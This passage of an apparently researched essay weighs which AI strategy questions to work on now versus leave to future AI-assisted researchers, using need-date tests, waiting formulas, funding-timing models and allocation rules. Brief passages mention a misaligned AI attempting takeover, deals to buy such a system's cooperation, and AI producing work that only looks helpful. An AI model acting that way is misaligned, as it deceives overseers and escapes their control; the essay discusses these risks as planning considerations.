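With perfect correlation, AI help always arrives before the need date. When progress is fast, help arrives in 2028 and the need date is 2029 or 2033. When progress is slow, help arrives in 2036 and the need date is 2040. The bottom row describes something closer to AI that is good at engineering but slow to become good at strategy, so decisions come up a few years before AI can give useful advice on them. If the need date is 2029, help arrives in 2031, and whenever help arrives in 2036, the need date is 2033.

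For the space question, a value between 0 and 0.29 seems most plausible, because AI progress drives both dates, although diplomatic schedules also matter. At 0.15, the space question would have to be nearly five times as important as the review question to justify assigning it the next researcher. Someone who expects AI companies to automate engineering long before judgement should use a higher value.

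The director could also try to delay when answers are needed or bring AI help forward. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that society can use superintelligence to think first. If this turned every 2033 need date into 2040, the chance that AI help would come too late would fall from 29% to 14%, assuming independence. Bringing help forward from 2036 to 2032 in the slowest scenario would reduce the chance by the same amount, and it might help with many other questions too. Researchers can bring help forward by collecting good training data, writing well-defined questions for AI systems, and removing bureaucratic obstacles to using them.

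The formula assumes that AI help is all or nothing, that people can produce a good answer if they have time, and that someone will notice when a question becomes urgent. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared working to prevent evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. A reader of *Superintelligence 29* replied that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to see, but the moment when safety work becomes possible might not be obvious and might come too late. The reader suggested naming a clear signal in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of such a signal for the start of an intelligence explosion, which is when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. The director could likewise decide to reopen the space question as soon as any government proposes treaty language about other star systems.

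### Seven areas of research

Vaintrob and colleagues apply their reasoning to seven areas of AI strategy, including deals with AIs, AI welfare and acausal trade. Deals with AIs would give a misaligned AI system something it wants in return for cooperation. AI welfare concerns whether AI systems can be harmed or benefited in ways that matter morally, and what people should do about it. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate, each acting on its reasoning about what the other would do.

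| Area | Postpone | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI, and study of what legal systems do now and what else could do it |
| Alignment of superintelligence | Plans that drop superintelligence into a world otherwise like today's | Risks from earlier systems, AI trustworthy enough to help with later problems, better concepts |
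| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only much stronger AI would make possible | Nearer-term concentration of power, coalitions against later coups, the effects of precedents |
| Space governance | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Concepts, coalitions, and some study of what could happen fairly soon after the early period |
| Deals with AIs | Exactly which preferences would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI able to make deals will come early enough, and how long a supporting coalition would take to build |
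| AI welfare | Which ways of deploying AI improve its welfare, and exactly how companies should respond to AI's reports about itself | Provisional precautions, early decisions that would be hard to reverse, likely public opinion |
| Acausal trade | Most of the detailed arguments | Conceptual foundations, and any cases that could matter early |

Only some questions in each area can wait, so a director who closed the whole space team would be misapplying the method. Asking when an issue will arise is nearly always worthwhile. The further ahead a question looks, the more general it has to be to deserve attention now. The authors would study which features of the world at the end of the early period make a good outcome likely, and perhaps look as far ahead as a hundredfold increase in the global economy. They doubt that anyone can get reliable advice by reasoning backwards from a more distant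 future.

The sorting also depends on assumptions that the essay explicitly leaves undefended. The essay accepts that direct work on superintelligence could be reasonable on some worldviews. One is that AI will become superintelligent so abruptly that it leaves little or no time beforehand for good AI strategic analysis. METR's reports of November 2026, which came out after the essay, make that view easier to hold. But if superintelligence arrives within a year or so, people may not be able to finish an answer either, and the remaining time would be best spent on problems where a rough answer helps.

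AI welfare is the area with the fullest public debate about punting. Oscar Delaney's *Is AI welfare work puntable?* sets out the case for waiting. The work requires progress on consciousness, which is famously difficult, and far fewer AI systems will exist in the next few years than in the far future. After an intelligence explosion, AI could do millions of years' worth of human research on the subject within months or years.

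Delaney's main reply is that perhaps nobody will do that research or act on it. An AI system or a small group of people could take power early and impose their existing values. Or different groups might launch missions to other stars at different times, without a common decision, and take their current attitudes to digital minds with them. Even a careful collective inquiry might reach different conclusions depending on where it started. Delaney thinks these possibilities are likely enough that the prospect of later AI research makes today's work a few times less valuable, rather than orders of magnitude less. If there were a two in three chance that a later inquiry would put everything right whatever people believed beforehand, today's work would keep a third of its value.

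The same essay includes a counterargument. Suppose a future guided by wise reflection is worth 100 and one without it is worth 5. Making the worse future 1% better adds at most 0.05 to the expected value, while shifting one percentage point of probability from the worse future to the better one adds 0.95, or 19 times as much. On those numbers, people should work on making wise reflection happen and leave welfare to that reflection. Delaney answers that a future with vast numbers of mistreated minds could be worth far less than zero, so preventing it could be very valuable.

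The resulting priorities are close to those of Vaintrob and colleagues. Delaney would mostly defer hard technical and philosophical work on AI welfare and focus on strategy, modest policies and recruiting people who can do the research later. *Open strategic questions for digital minds* also partly accepts the case for deferring this work, but recommends that people work on legal frameworks and on avoiding harmful, hard-to-undo commitments before superintelligence arrives.

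They differ more on technical work related to deals. Delaney considers it very valuable to learn what AI systems want and which of their preferences would be easy to satisfy, because a system that already gets most of what it wants has less reason to attempt a takeover. Vaintrob and colleagues don't expect deals to affect safety during the early period. They disagree about when this work will be needed, and a better forecast of when AI systems could credibly accept or refuse an offer would do more to settle that than further argument about how much deals matter.

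### Reasons not to wait

The clearest exceptions are problems that arrive before good AI advice does. MacAskill and Moorhouse include human power grabs in this group. People could probably use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country before any AI system could seize one alone, because the AI would have willing human partners who already held some power. Better AI developed later couldn't restore the balance if the people who had seized power controlled it.

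Long lead times can also turn a late-stage question into an early-stage one. Suppose a country must have defences against a new biological threat by 2033 and needs four years to build them. It must then decide what to build by 2029. With the earlier probabilities for AI help, the chance that the help comes too late rises from 30% to 70%. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up the negotiators much. Officials need time to learn the background to decisions they will still make themselves. Elections and appointments in the next few years will partly determine who has power during an intelligence explosion. Leaving a question for later is safest when thinking is the only thing that takes time, so finding out which preparations need other slow steps is itself an early-stage task.

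Some records can't be created afterwards. A reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an essay about alignment research, pointed out that AI may one day do most of the analysis in ageing research, but it will need data on people's health over decades, which someone has to be collecting now. Similarly, for the checks question, if nobody records how often officials refuse improper orders before AI takes over their work, later researchers will have no baseline, however capable their tools are.

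Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A government may well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share, so it might not want to sign a treaty even if AI could by then draft a much better one.

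Norms can also become fixed early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and they note that the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They also cite autonomous weapons. Governments have since given experts two years to draw up a text on these weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Research that might influence that text is needed before the end of 2028, even if the rules matter most in the 2040s.

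On AI welfare, Delaney argues that norms are easier to establish now, while companies are fairly receptive and have to give up little to protect AI systems. Moral change has also been slow, with the movements against slavery and for women's rights taking decades or centuries. But a norm that is hard to change is a problem if it is wrong, and people know very little about AI welfare. This risk, which Delaney acknowledges, is a reason to prefer small measures, such as letting AI systems leave abusive conversations, over a declaration of rights that later evidence might contradict.

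Coalition building has a similar justification. Vaintrob and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI strategic advice, and they expect alliances formed in the early period to last some way beyond it. An excellent AI-written plan for sharing space resources would still need governments that cared about the subject. Supporters can begin to meet and build trust before anyone has a finished theory of how to divide galaxies, so coalition building justifies some work on space governance but not all of it.

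It is harder to decide whether to leave new concepts to AI-assisted researchers. The paper gives conceptual work high priority, partly because AI might be slow to take it over. One example is the question of how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities could live together well, which may matter only late but could need a long sequence of ideas, each building on the one before. Sceptics can reply that fundamental problems fail the need-date test, because people are unlikely to solve them in time for the next few years' decisions, and later researchers with better tools would probably find the same insights. Conceptual work is also unusually hard to evaluate.

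That objection is strongest against attempts at complete theories, but a modest concept can help immediately. For example, someone studying the checks question this year would benefit from a clear distinction between an official who approves a decision and one who could realistically have refused it. The institute would benefit again from the same month of work if the distinction also helped AI systems analyse governments in 2031.

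### Preparing unfinished work for AI to continue

As with hiring, it may be easier to give work to AI if you know how to do it yourself. If the institute's staff have written even one careful analysis of how to divide up space resources, they will know which mistakes are tempting and what a good argument looks like, and they can turn this knowledge into instructions and marking criteria. Epoch could judge its models' reports in such detail because its own staff write reports of the same kind. An institute could go as far as treating strategy research mainly as preparation for handing it over to AI, but how far it should go depends on how it wants to bet.

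In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that it is reasonable to work now even on problems that people alone couldn't solve for decades. When capable AI researchers arrive, people will have to choose what the AIs work on. A partly developed agenda would give people something specific to assign, so they would rely less on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising. The argument mostly supports work in fields such as decision theory and agent foundations (the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals), because research on today's language models is more likely to have uses soon anyway.

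This changes what the need-date test should measure. The early work now produces a guide for whoever continues it, rather than an answer, and the guide is needed by the day AI can start. A good guide would be useful to the same AI whose help would make a human answer redundant, so the argument works even for someone who is certain that AI will arrive soon.

Leaving questions to AI-assisted researchers only works if someone picks up the agenda. One reader argued that AI companies would direct most of their automated researchers, so an agenda their leaders didn't respect wouldn't be pursued. Another replied that companies compete closely and sell access to nearly their best models, so outside researchers could use those models themselves. That is true today but might not last. If AI research accelerates enough, a company that keeps its newest model private for 90 days could gain a lead as large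 as GPT-4's over GPT-2. Companies might also use most of their computing power for their own research, which would hinder outside projects that need many experiments more than it would hinder a study of space treaties.

The same discussion raised objections to the agendas themselves. A fundamentally mistaken agenda could send thousands of AI researchers in the wrong direction, when they might have found a better one without it. The AI might be untrustworthy and produce work that only looks helpful, which is especially dangerous in fields where people struggle to check the results. Researchers who have spent their careers on slow theoretical problems also have an obvious motive to believe that those problems are just as worthwhile if timelines are short.

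The most serious drawback is time. The reader who raised it accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Nesov doesn't estimate the size of the benefit. The argument justifies a large programme only if the guidance is worth more than the early-stage research those people could have done instead.

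A small programme is much easier to justify, because with logarithmic returns the first month of work on an agenda is worth far more than later months. Spending a month on each of 12 late-stage questions would take one researcher-year, a sixteenth of the institute's annual effort. Each short agenda could list the main options, the assumptions that would change the answer and the arguments that have already failed. It should also describe how to recognise a bad answer, because AI systems may not be able to recognise one themselves.

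## When is it better to wait for better tools than to start now?

### The waiting formula

Someone who expects better tools can sometimes finish a job sooner by starting it later. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), a half-joking paper, works out when this happens for someone with a fixed budget and a long calculation to run. Under Moore's law, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles about every 18 months, so the buyer could start today on a slow machine or wait and then start on a faster one.

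Suppose speed doubles every *D* months and the job would take *T* months on today's machine. Someone who waits *w* months before buying will finish after

*w* + *T* × 2^(−*w*/*D*) months.

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the calculation by about ln 2/*D* of its length, where *D* is the number of months computing speed takes to double. When *D* is 18, that is just under 4%. The delay and the time saved are equal when the calculation takes *D*/ln 2 months, or about 26. A shorter job should start immediately. A longer one, which would take *T* months on today's machines, should wait (*D*/ln 2) × ln(*T* × ln 2/*D*) months, until machines can do it in 26.

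| Length of the job on today's machine | Best wait | Total time, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 12 months |
| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 48 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months |

The 60-month job finishes a year sooner than if it had started today. The exact starting date matters little, because waiting 12 months gives a total of 50 months and waiting 36 months gives 51.

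Andrew Kennedy applied similar reasoning to interstellar travel in 2006, in what he called the wait calculation. If engines keep improving, a ship that leaves later can overtake one that leaves today. There is a best time to launch, and ships that leave after it never catch up with one that left then.

The formula assumes that the buyer keeps the first machine until the job is done, just as a crew travelling between stars can't easily fit a new engine. But researchers who use AI can usually switch to a new model soon after it comes out, and when upgrades are free, waiting never makes a project finish sooner. If the 60-month job could always move to the latest computer at no cost, starting today would finish it in about 31 months, compared with 48 months for waiting until the best time to buy a single machine.

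### Starting late to save labour

Waiting can still save labour, which the institute can use for other questions in the meantime. Suppose the answer from a 24-month project is needed by month 36 and nobody will use it earlier. Under the formula, the project should start now because 24 months is below the threshold. But if tools double in speed every 18 months, a team that starts in month 27 needs only eight and a half months, even without upgrading its tools along the way. It finishes just in time and saves more than 15 months of work.

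That plan fails if the tools improve more slowly. If speed doubles every 36 months, a team that starts in month 27 needs 14 months and finishes five months late. Starting in month 18 would be safer, because the project would take 12 months with fast improvement or 17 with slow improvement, meeting the need date either way. *Simulations* (2012), an essay on the pitfalls of computer simulation, gives the waiting formula and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Any trend in AI could fail too, so a team that waits should set a date for checking whether its tools have improved.

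Tools also speed up some tasks much more than others. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours that AI was much more useful to friends doing machine learning research than to someone who makes grant decisions and does "weird thinking". The case for waiting is therefore strongest for research that is mostly engineering. If AI halves coding time every year, a program that needs 12 months of coding today will need three months in two years.

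Changing the order of the work may achieve more than waiting. Suppose a project consists of 12 months of coding, which gets faster at that rate, and 12 months of design and argument, which doesn't get faster. A team that codes first takes 24 months, while one that leaves the coding until last takes 18, because by then the coding takes only six months.

Some code is still worth writing early. A small prototype can reveal that the design is wrong before anyone has spent a year on it. Other researchers may need certain software before they can begin, and whoever finds a security flaw in a system people rely on should report it before an attacker finds it too. It is reasonable to ask why any large engineering project has to happen this year, and reasons like these justify going ahead.

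Other steps take the same time however good the tools are. If a study needs four rounds of discussion with officials, and they take six months to respond to each draft, it has to start two years before its results are needed. Even if AI could write each draft in an afternoon, the study would finish only slightly sooner.

METR's 3.6-month doubling time is the wrong value for *D* because it measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, not how quickly people finish projects. A model that can complete tasks twice as long may be no faster at the short ones. An institute may notice no change for months, until AI can reliably do one whole part of a project, and then find that this part takes almost no time. Using 3.6 months as *D* would lower the threshold to about five months, and a 24-month project would seem to gain from an eight-month wait.

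In a METR trial, software developers took longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't. Cotra, who described the trial to 80,000 Hours, didn't expect that to remain true, and the tools used are now well out of date. Still, the slowdown happened while time horizons were already growing quickly. The director would learn more about *D* by giving staff similar assignments every six months and recording how long they take.

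### Ord's reasons for working early or late

Even if tools never improved, an hour of work could be worth more in one year than in another. In his 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Ord gives one main reason to work later, which he calls nearsightedness: the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might discover that another risk was more urgent, that a different part of AI safety mattered more, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway.

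Against this he sets four reasons to work earlier:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether a movement is heading in the right direction and changing direction if it isn't. The sooner it turns, the less effort it wastes.
- **Self-improvement** covers education, better organisation and political influence, provided the gains last and need little upkeep. People who make these gains early have longer to use them.
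- **Growth** is work that increases the amount of labour available later, such as investing money or persuading other people to join. Ord warns that very fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.
- **Serial depth** matters when each stage of a project depends on the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord is least certain about this reason, since the examples he knew from business needed a head start of only a couple of years.

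He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks had less than a tenth of the expected value if done early rather than later, and that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended more work on direction, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more of the research on specific risks after that.

Those recommendations depended on forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, so he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, only slightly earlier than the survey's date, but 12 years have passed since he made those recommendations. The decade he set aside for growth ended in 2024.

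Growth loses the most value when less time is left. Ord guessed that an extra hour of early movement building could produce 100 hours of later work. A movement growing by 20% a year would take about 25 years to multiply an hour that much, and in five years would turn it into only two and a half hours. Ordinary investments, which he expected to double in two or three decades, would barely grow in five years. Self-improvement also loses value, unless the training is short or teaches something that AI won't soon do better, such as judging AI's own work.

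Course setting remains a much stronger reason to start early because its benefits come quickly. If eight of the institute's researchers are on the wrong question, moving them a year sooner saves eight researcher-years, whether AI transforms the world in 2030 or 2050. Serial depth becomes more important as time runs short, since adding people or AI systems does little to speed up a project whose stages must follow one another. Nearsightedness matters less for decisions that are now close, but it still applies fully to the space question, whose circumstances are about as hard to foresee as they were in 2014.

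People who replied to Ord added that direct research can also help a movement grow. One reader argued in 2014 that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, whereas talking about it attracts people who like to talk. Researchers also learn things by trying a problem that they can't learn by planning, and a group that keeps postponing the work may disband before it starts. Ord had already allowed for some early research of this kind because he thought it helps with direction and growth.

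In January 2026, an editor at the EA Forum asked whether the effective altruism movement should have focused more on growth and less on research over the previous decade. A commenter who favoured growth thought the movement still had too little talent and power to tackle the biggest problems, and that people had several times drained resources from successful recruitment efforts. Only a few people answered, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Ord's view of what a movement should do when it has 25 years.

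### Option value

Waiting can also let people learn more before they make a choice they can't reverse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the economics of this in 1974, as did Claude Henry separately that year. If a government builds a dam that floods a valley, nobody can restore the valley later. A planner who expects to learn more about the valley's value should therefore not approve the dam merely because its expected benefits slightly exceed its expected costs.

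Suppose governments must decide whether to sign a permanent charter on the resources of other star systems. They think the charter is equally likely to be sound, and worth 100, or flawed, and worth −60. Signing now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. But the institute will find out within a year whether the charter is sound, so if the governments wait, they can sign a sound charter and reject a flawed one. Even if the delay reduces the value of a sound charter to 90, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 = 45.

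Without the institute's finding, a year's delay would reduce the expected value from 20 to 15. The finding is therefore worth 30 to governments that have kept their choice open, and nothing to those that have already signed. The value of being able to use later information is called option value.

The case for waiting depends on the choice being hard to reverse. If governments could sign now and withdraw from a flawed charter a year later at a loss of 10, signing now would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, the same as waiting. If withdrawing meant a smaller loss, they should sign at once and correct any mistake later. Option value is rarely a reason to postpone research, because a researcher who spends a month on the space question can drop it the next month. A permanent charter, or a public promise that many people rely on, is much harder to undo.

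Waiting can also close options. If the other governments might lose interest in the charter during the year, the expected value of waiting falls. At a 56% chance that they will, waiting is worth 20, the same as signing immediately. If the chance is higher, the governments should sign even though they aren't sure about the charter, because they couldn't get the opportunity back once it was lost.

*we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for bolder funders of AI safety, applies this reasoning to politics. Unlike a dollar spent in 2028, a dollar spent in 2026 could help candidates in that year's US midterm elections and influence the Trump administration while it was still working out its position on AI. The midterms have since taken place, so the money that donors held back can no longer help candidates in them, however well they invested it.

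Slow projects have a similar problem. Forethought gives the example of a strong AI safety community in China, which would be most valuable if transformative AI arrives late but would probably take a long time to build. Someone who waits to see whether AI arrives late may have too little time left to build the community.

Keeping options open can therefore require spending now. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go. The government would fund, among other things, ways to see who has large amounts of computing power, technology for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans. A president who wanted a verified agreement in 2029 could not get one if nobody had started developing the verification technology by then.

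### Spending now or saving for AI labour

The institute's funders can save money for later, although the institute can't save its researchers' time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast funders should spend that money. In the model, a single funder controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year, the funder can spend money on research or on influence over AI developers, or save it.

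With Cook's best guesses for the parameters, the stocks of money *M* and research *R* change as follows, where *x* is yearly spending on research, *y* is yearly spending on influence and *r* is the rate of return:

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

Savings earn a return, and research slowly goes out of date. Influence follows a similar equation, but it loses half its value in about three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work helps most in the middle of the curve and little at either end. The funder chooses the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates and discounted by 2% a year for the risk of other catastrophes.

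The exponent of 0.3 is a strong reason to spend early, because doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Leaving interest and decay aside, a funder who spends one unit a year for ten years gets ten units of research, while one who saves all ten units and spends them in the last year gets about two. The saver would need the money to grow more than 200-fold to catch up.

Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, when they were spending at most 3%. If making AI safe is moderately difficult, the best average annual rate up to 2030 is about 30% with a median arrival date of 2030, 12% with 2040 and 10% with 2050. They also added a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AI arrives that gives the funder time to spend some of the remaining money. A one-year warning improved the funder's results by 56%. It also made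 it optimal to spend somewhat faster before the warning, though one might expect the opposite.

The precise percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". In an earlier and simpler model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AI arrives soon. In the comments on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader wondered whether that paper's model refuted itself, because spending peaks after the single most likely year of AI's arrival.

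The model's inputs were also soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion as the community's total wealth and assumed that it was growing by 20% a year. More than half of it was Sam Bankman-Fried's, and his company FTX collapsed less than a month after they published. A funder who had followed the model and spent faster would at least have turned more of that money into research before it disappeared.

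The model barely covers the possibility that AI will do the research. Cook and Corlouer suggest that users who expect this could raise the model's returns to spending during the fire alarm, which could reverse the result. Money spent in a hurry buys little partly because organisations can hire and train only so many people in a year. If a funder could rent 10,000 capable AI researchers for a month, the exponent might rise from 0.3 towards 1. At 1, the ten saved units would buy as much research in the last year as they would have bought over ten years.

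MacAskill and Tom Davidson defend roughly this view in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They think philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously can expect their investments to grow 10- to 100-fold, and that AI workers will remove the hiring bottleneck. They conclude that most philanthropic money should be saved until the intelligence explosion, although the case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill's main worry is that giving money away well may depend on learning from a series of real projects, which more AI thinking can't speed up. He returned to the value of buying AI labour in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

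In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), written for the funding platform Manifund, argues for 30% to 50%, because other donors also own shares in AI companies. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the year's funding. If they wait until the money has grown to $10 billion, the other donors will have grown richer too, and $10 billion might be 1% of that year's giving. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of the total, waiting would reduce it by a factor of 50.

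Those amounts look very high, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If a donor's savings grow tenfold and total funding grows more than tenfold, the donor's share falls. Cheaper AI labour doesn't change this, since everyone else can buy it too. Manifund has an interest in donors giving sooner, because it distributes their money, but its point about other donors is sound. Carol N also argues that new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, so giving now creates better organisations to fund later.

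The disagreement partly depends on what donors want to achieve. A commenter on the essay quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks that saved money will arrive after humanity has either lost or begun to win, when funding will be abundant. In reply, Carol N says that MacAskill sees enormous differences between the futures in which humanity survives. On that view, the best time to influence which of those futures happens may be during the intelligence explosion. A donor who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has much less reason to wait.

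Saving for AI labour also works only if someone will sell it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a foundation holding billions of dollars for this purpose would face two risks. A leading company might keep its best models to itself, or computing power might become so valuable for building the next AI that only AI developers could afford it. Cotra expected competition to keep good models on sale at least at the start of an intelligence explosion. To protect against high prices, a foundation could own chips and rent them out until it needs them, or hold shares that rise with the price of computing.

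Such shares could also crash. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cites an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and would, if anything, have guessed higher. Another suggests that a crash might matter less than it seems, because funding may be worth much less if AI progress has stalled. But most large donors to AI safety would lose money at the same time, and by Carol N's reasoning each remaining dollar would then be a larger share of the total. This gives at least some funders a reason to keep part of their savings out of AI.

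A foundation might also react too slowly. Cotra said that a grant at Open Philanthropy could pass through as many as four layers of approval, and that managers would be afraid of spending billions on a false alarm. She suggested repeatedly testing how much of the foundation's and its grantees' work AI can do, and tracking whether the share of money spent on AI labour rises as the models improve.

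The institute's equivalent choice is whether to leave one of its 16 posts empty and save the salary. Suppose it does this for three years, after which the same money buys 100 times as much work. The savings would buy 300 researcher-years of analysis, but the other 15 posts would by then be producing 1,500 a year, so the institute would gain about ten weeks of output. In exchange, it would lose a sixteenth of its work for three years, including work on the checks question, which governments need answered within 18 months.

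## How far should the prospect of later AI work reduce a question's share today?

### Ord's calculation

Someone sure that AI help would arrive in time could leave nearly all late-stage work to it. In a comment on *Which questions can’t we punt?*, Ord accepts that the essay's argument holds for questions that are certain to receive over 100 times as much work before their answers are needed as people could do now. But he is very unsure which questions those are, and shows that this uncertainty greatly weakens the argument.

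His simplified calculation has two outcomes. With probability *q*, AI-assisted researchers do over 100 times as much work on the question in time. Otherwise they add a negligible amount, perhaps because the intelligence explosion is happening inside a company that doesn't use its systems for this kind of work, the question needs skills that AI is slow to acquire, or the need date comes earlier than expected.

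If returns are logarithmic, 100 times as much later work reduces the value of an extra researcher-year today to about a hundredth. Compared with a world where no AI help is coming, the expected value of that year is therefore

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 1/101.

This is 0.505 when *q* is 50% and 0.109 when *q* is 90%. The second term never adds more than 0.01, so the result is close to 1 − *q*. The last few percentage points of *q* matter most. Raising the chance of AI help from zero to 90% divides the value of a researcher-year by nine, and raising it from 90% to certainty divides the value by another 11.

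Halving the value of a topic often won't change what a particular person should work on. Suppose that, ignoring AI, a specialist in space law could do work worth 3 on the space question or 1 on the checks question. They should stay with the space question as long as *q* is below two-thirds. Ord thinks gaps of more than a factor of two between someone's best options aren't especially rare, so he treats lateness as an important factor in choosing a topic but doesn't rule topics out on that basis alone.

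The need-date test is one way to estimate *q*, since its result is 1 − *q* if people can finish in time. For the space question, this gives a *q* of 71% if the dates are independent and 85% if they are somewhat correlated.

### The share rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for dividing the whole institute. Suppose a question has importance *I* and *x* researchers. With logarithmic returns, the expected value of their work is *I*(1 − *q*) ln *x*, plus a part that hardly depends on *x*. As in the baseline split, an extra researcher should be equally valuable on every question. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy uses this principle of equal marginal returns to choose among causes. Here it means that

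*I*(1 − *q*)/*x* = *λ*,

where *λ* is the same number for every question. Rearranging gives *x* = *I*(1 − *q*)/*λ*, so each question's share is proportional to its importance times the chance that AI help doesn't come in time.

The director could divide 16 researchers among three equally important questions in proportion to 1 − *q*. The checks question has a *q* of 0, because governments need the answer too soon for AI to help much. A treaty question, about how the United States and China could agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, has a *q* of 0.5. The director uses 0.9 for the space question. The values of 1 − *q* are then 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the checks question gets 10 researchers, the treaty question five and the space question one.

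If no AI help were coming, each question would get five and a third researchers. The prospect of AI help therefore takes only a third of a researcher from the treaty question, even though AI has an even chance of making that work redundant. Nearly all the extra researchers on the checks question come from the space question.

Ord points out that the rule still assigns quite a lot of work to late-stage questions, more than the low-effort first attempts that Vaintrob and colleagues recommend. The total also depends on how many such questions there are. An institute with one question like the checks question and ten like the space question, all equally important, should put half its staff on the late ones, with 0.8 of a researcher on each. Greater importance can make up for a high *q*. If the space question were ten times as important as the other two, it would get 6.4 researchers, the same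 as the checks question.

Importance in this rule must account for difficulty. In Cotton-Barratt's model for questions of unknown difficulty, the chance of an answer after *z* researcher-years is ln(*z*/*a*)/ln(*b*/*a*), where *a* and *b* are the least and the most work the question might take. If a question will take between one and 100 researcher-years, each doubling of effort adds 15 percentage points to the chance of an answer. If it could take up to 10,000, each doubling adds only 7.5 points, so the question should get half the share even if the answer would be just as valuable.

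### When returns are not logarithmic

More generally, the value of an extra researcher might be proportional to *x*^(−*η*), where *η* (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Logarithmic returns have an *η* of 1. Making *I*(1 − *q*)*x*^(−*η*) equal across questions gives shares proportional to

(*I*(1 − *q*))^(1/*η*).

| *η* | Effect of doubling total work on the value of extra work | Checks | Treaty | Space |
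|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant returns) | None | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (square-root returns) | Falls by 29% | 12.7 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | Falls by half | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Falls by three-quarters | 7.9 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

When returns diminish quickly, the checks question soon runs out of valuable work, so it makes sense to spread people out. When they diminish slowly, the director can keep adding people to the best question, and with constant returns everyone should work on one question. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish from a backyard, where the work needed is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Some research also has roughly constant returns, such as going through the laws of 200 countries one at a time. In such cases lateness can act as a filter. If a late question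 is twice as important as an early one, it should get all the researchers when *q* is 49% and none when *q* is 51%.

With square-root returns, early work on the space question also keeps about a tenth of its value even if AI help arrives. Allowing for this raises the question's share from 0.1 researchers to 0.4, still less than the one researcher it gets with logarithmic returns.

The right value of *η* depends on how scarce the best opportunities are. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives it for someone who takes the best opportunities first. If opportunities ten times as good are ten times as scarce, *η* is 1, which means returns are logarithmic. If they are 100 times as scarce, *η* is 0.5, and if they are only about three times as scarce, it is 2. In general, if the amount of work available at value *v* or better is proportional to *v*^(−*α*), then *η* = 1/*α*.

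Estimates for other kinds of work vary. The same essay reports that Open Philanthropy used an *η* of 0.375 for the charity recommender GiveWell in 2021, but that it later described returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company in which the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the computing power it uses, so *η* is 0.5. Neither figure comes from work much like macrostrategy. In the comments on the Pareto essay, Cotton-Barratt was still drawn to his logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought a different distribution might suit research funders, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to pay for.

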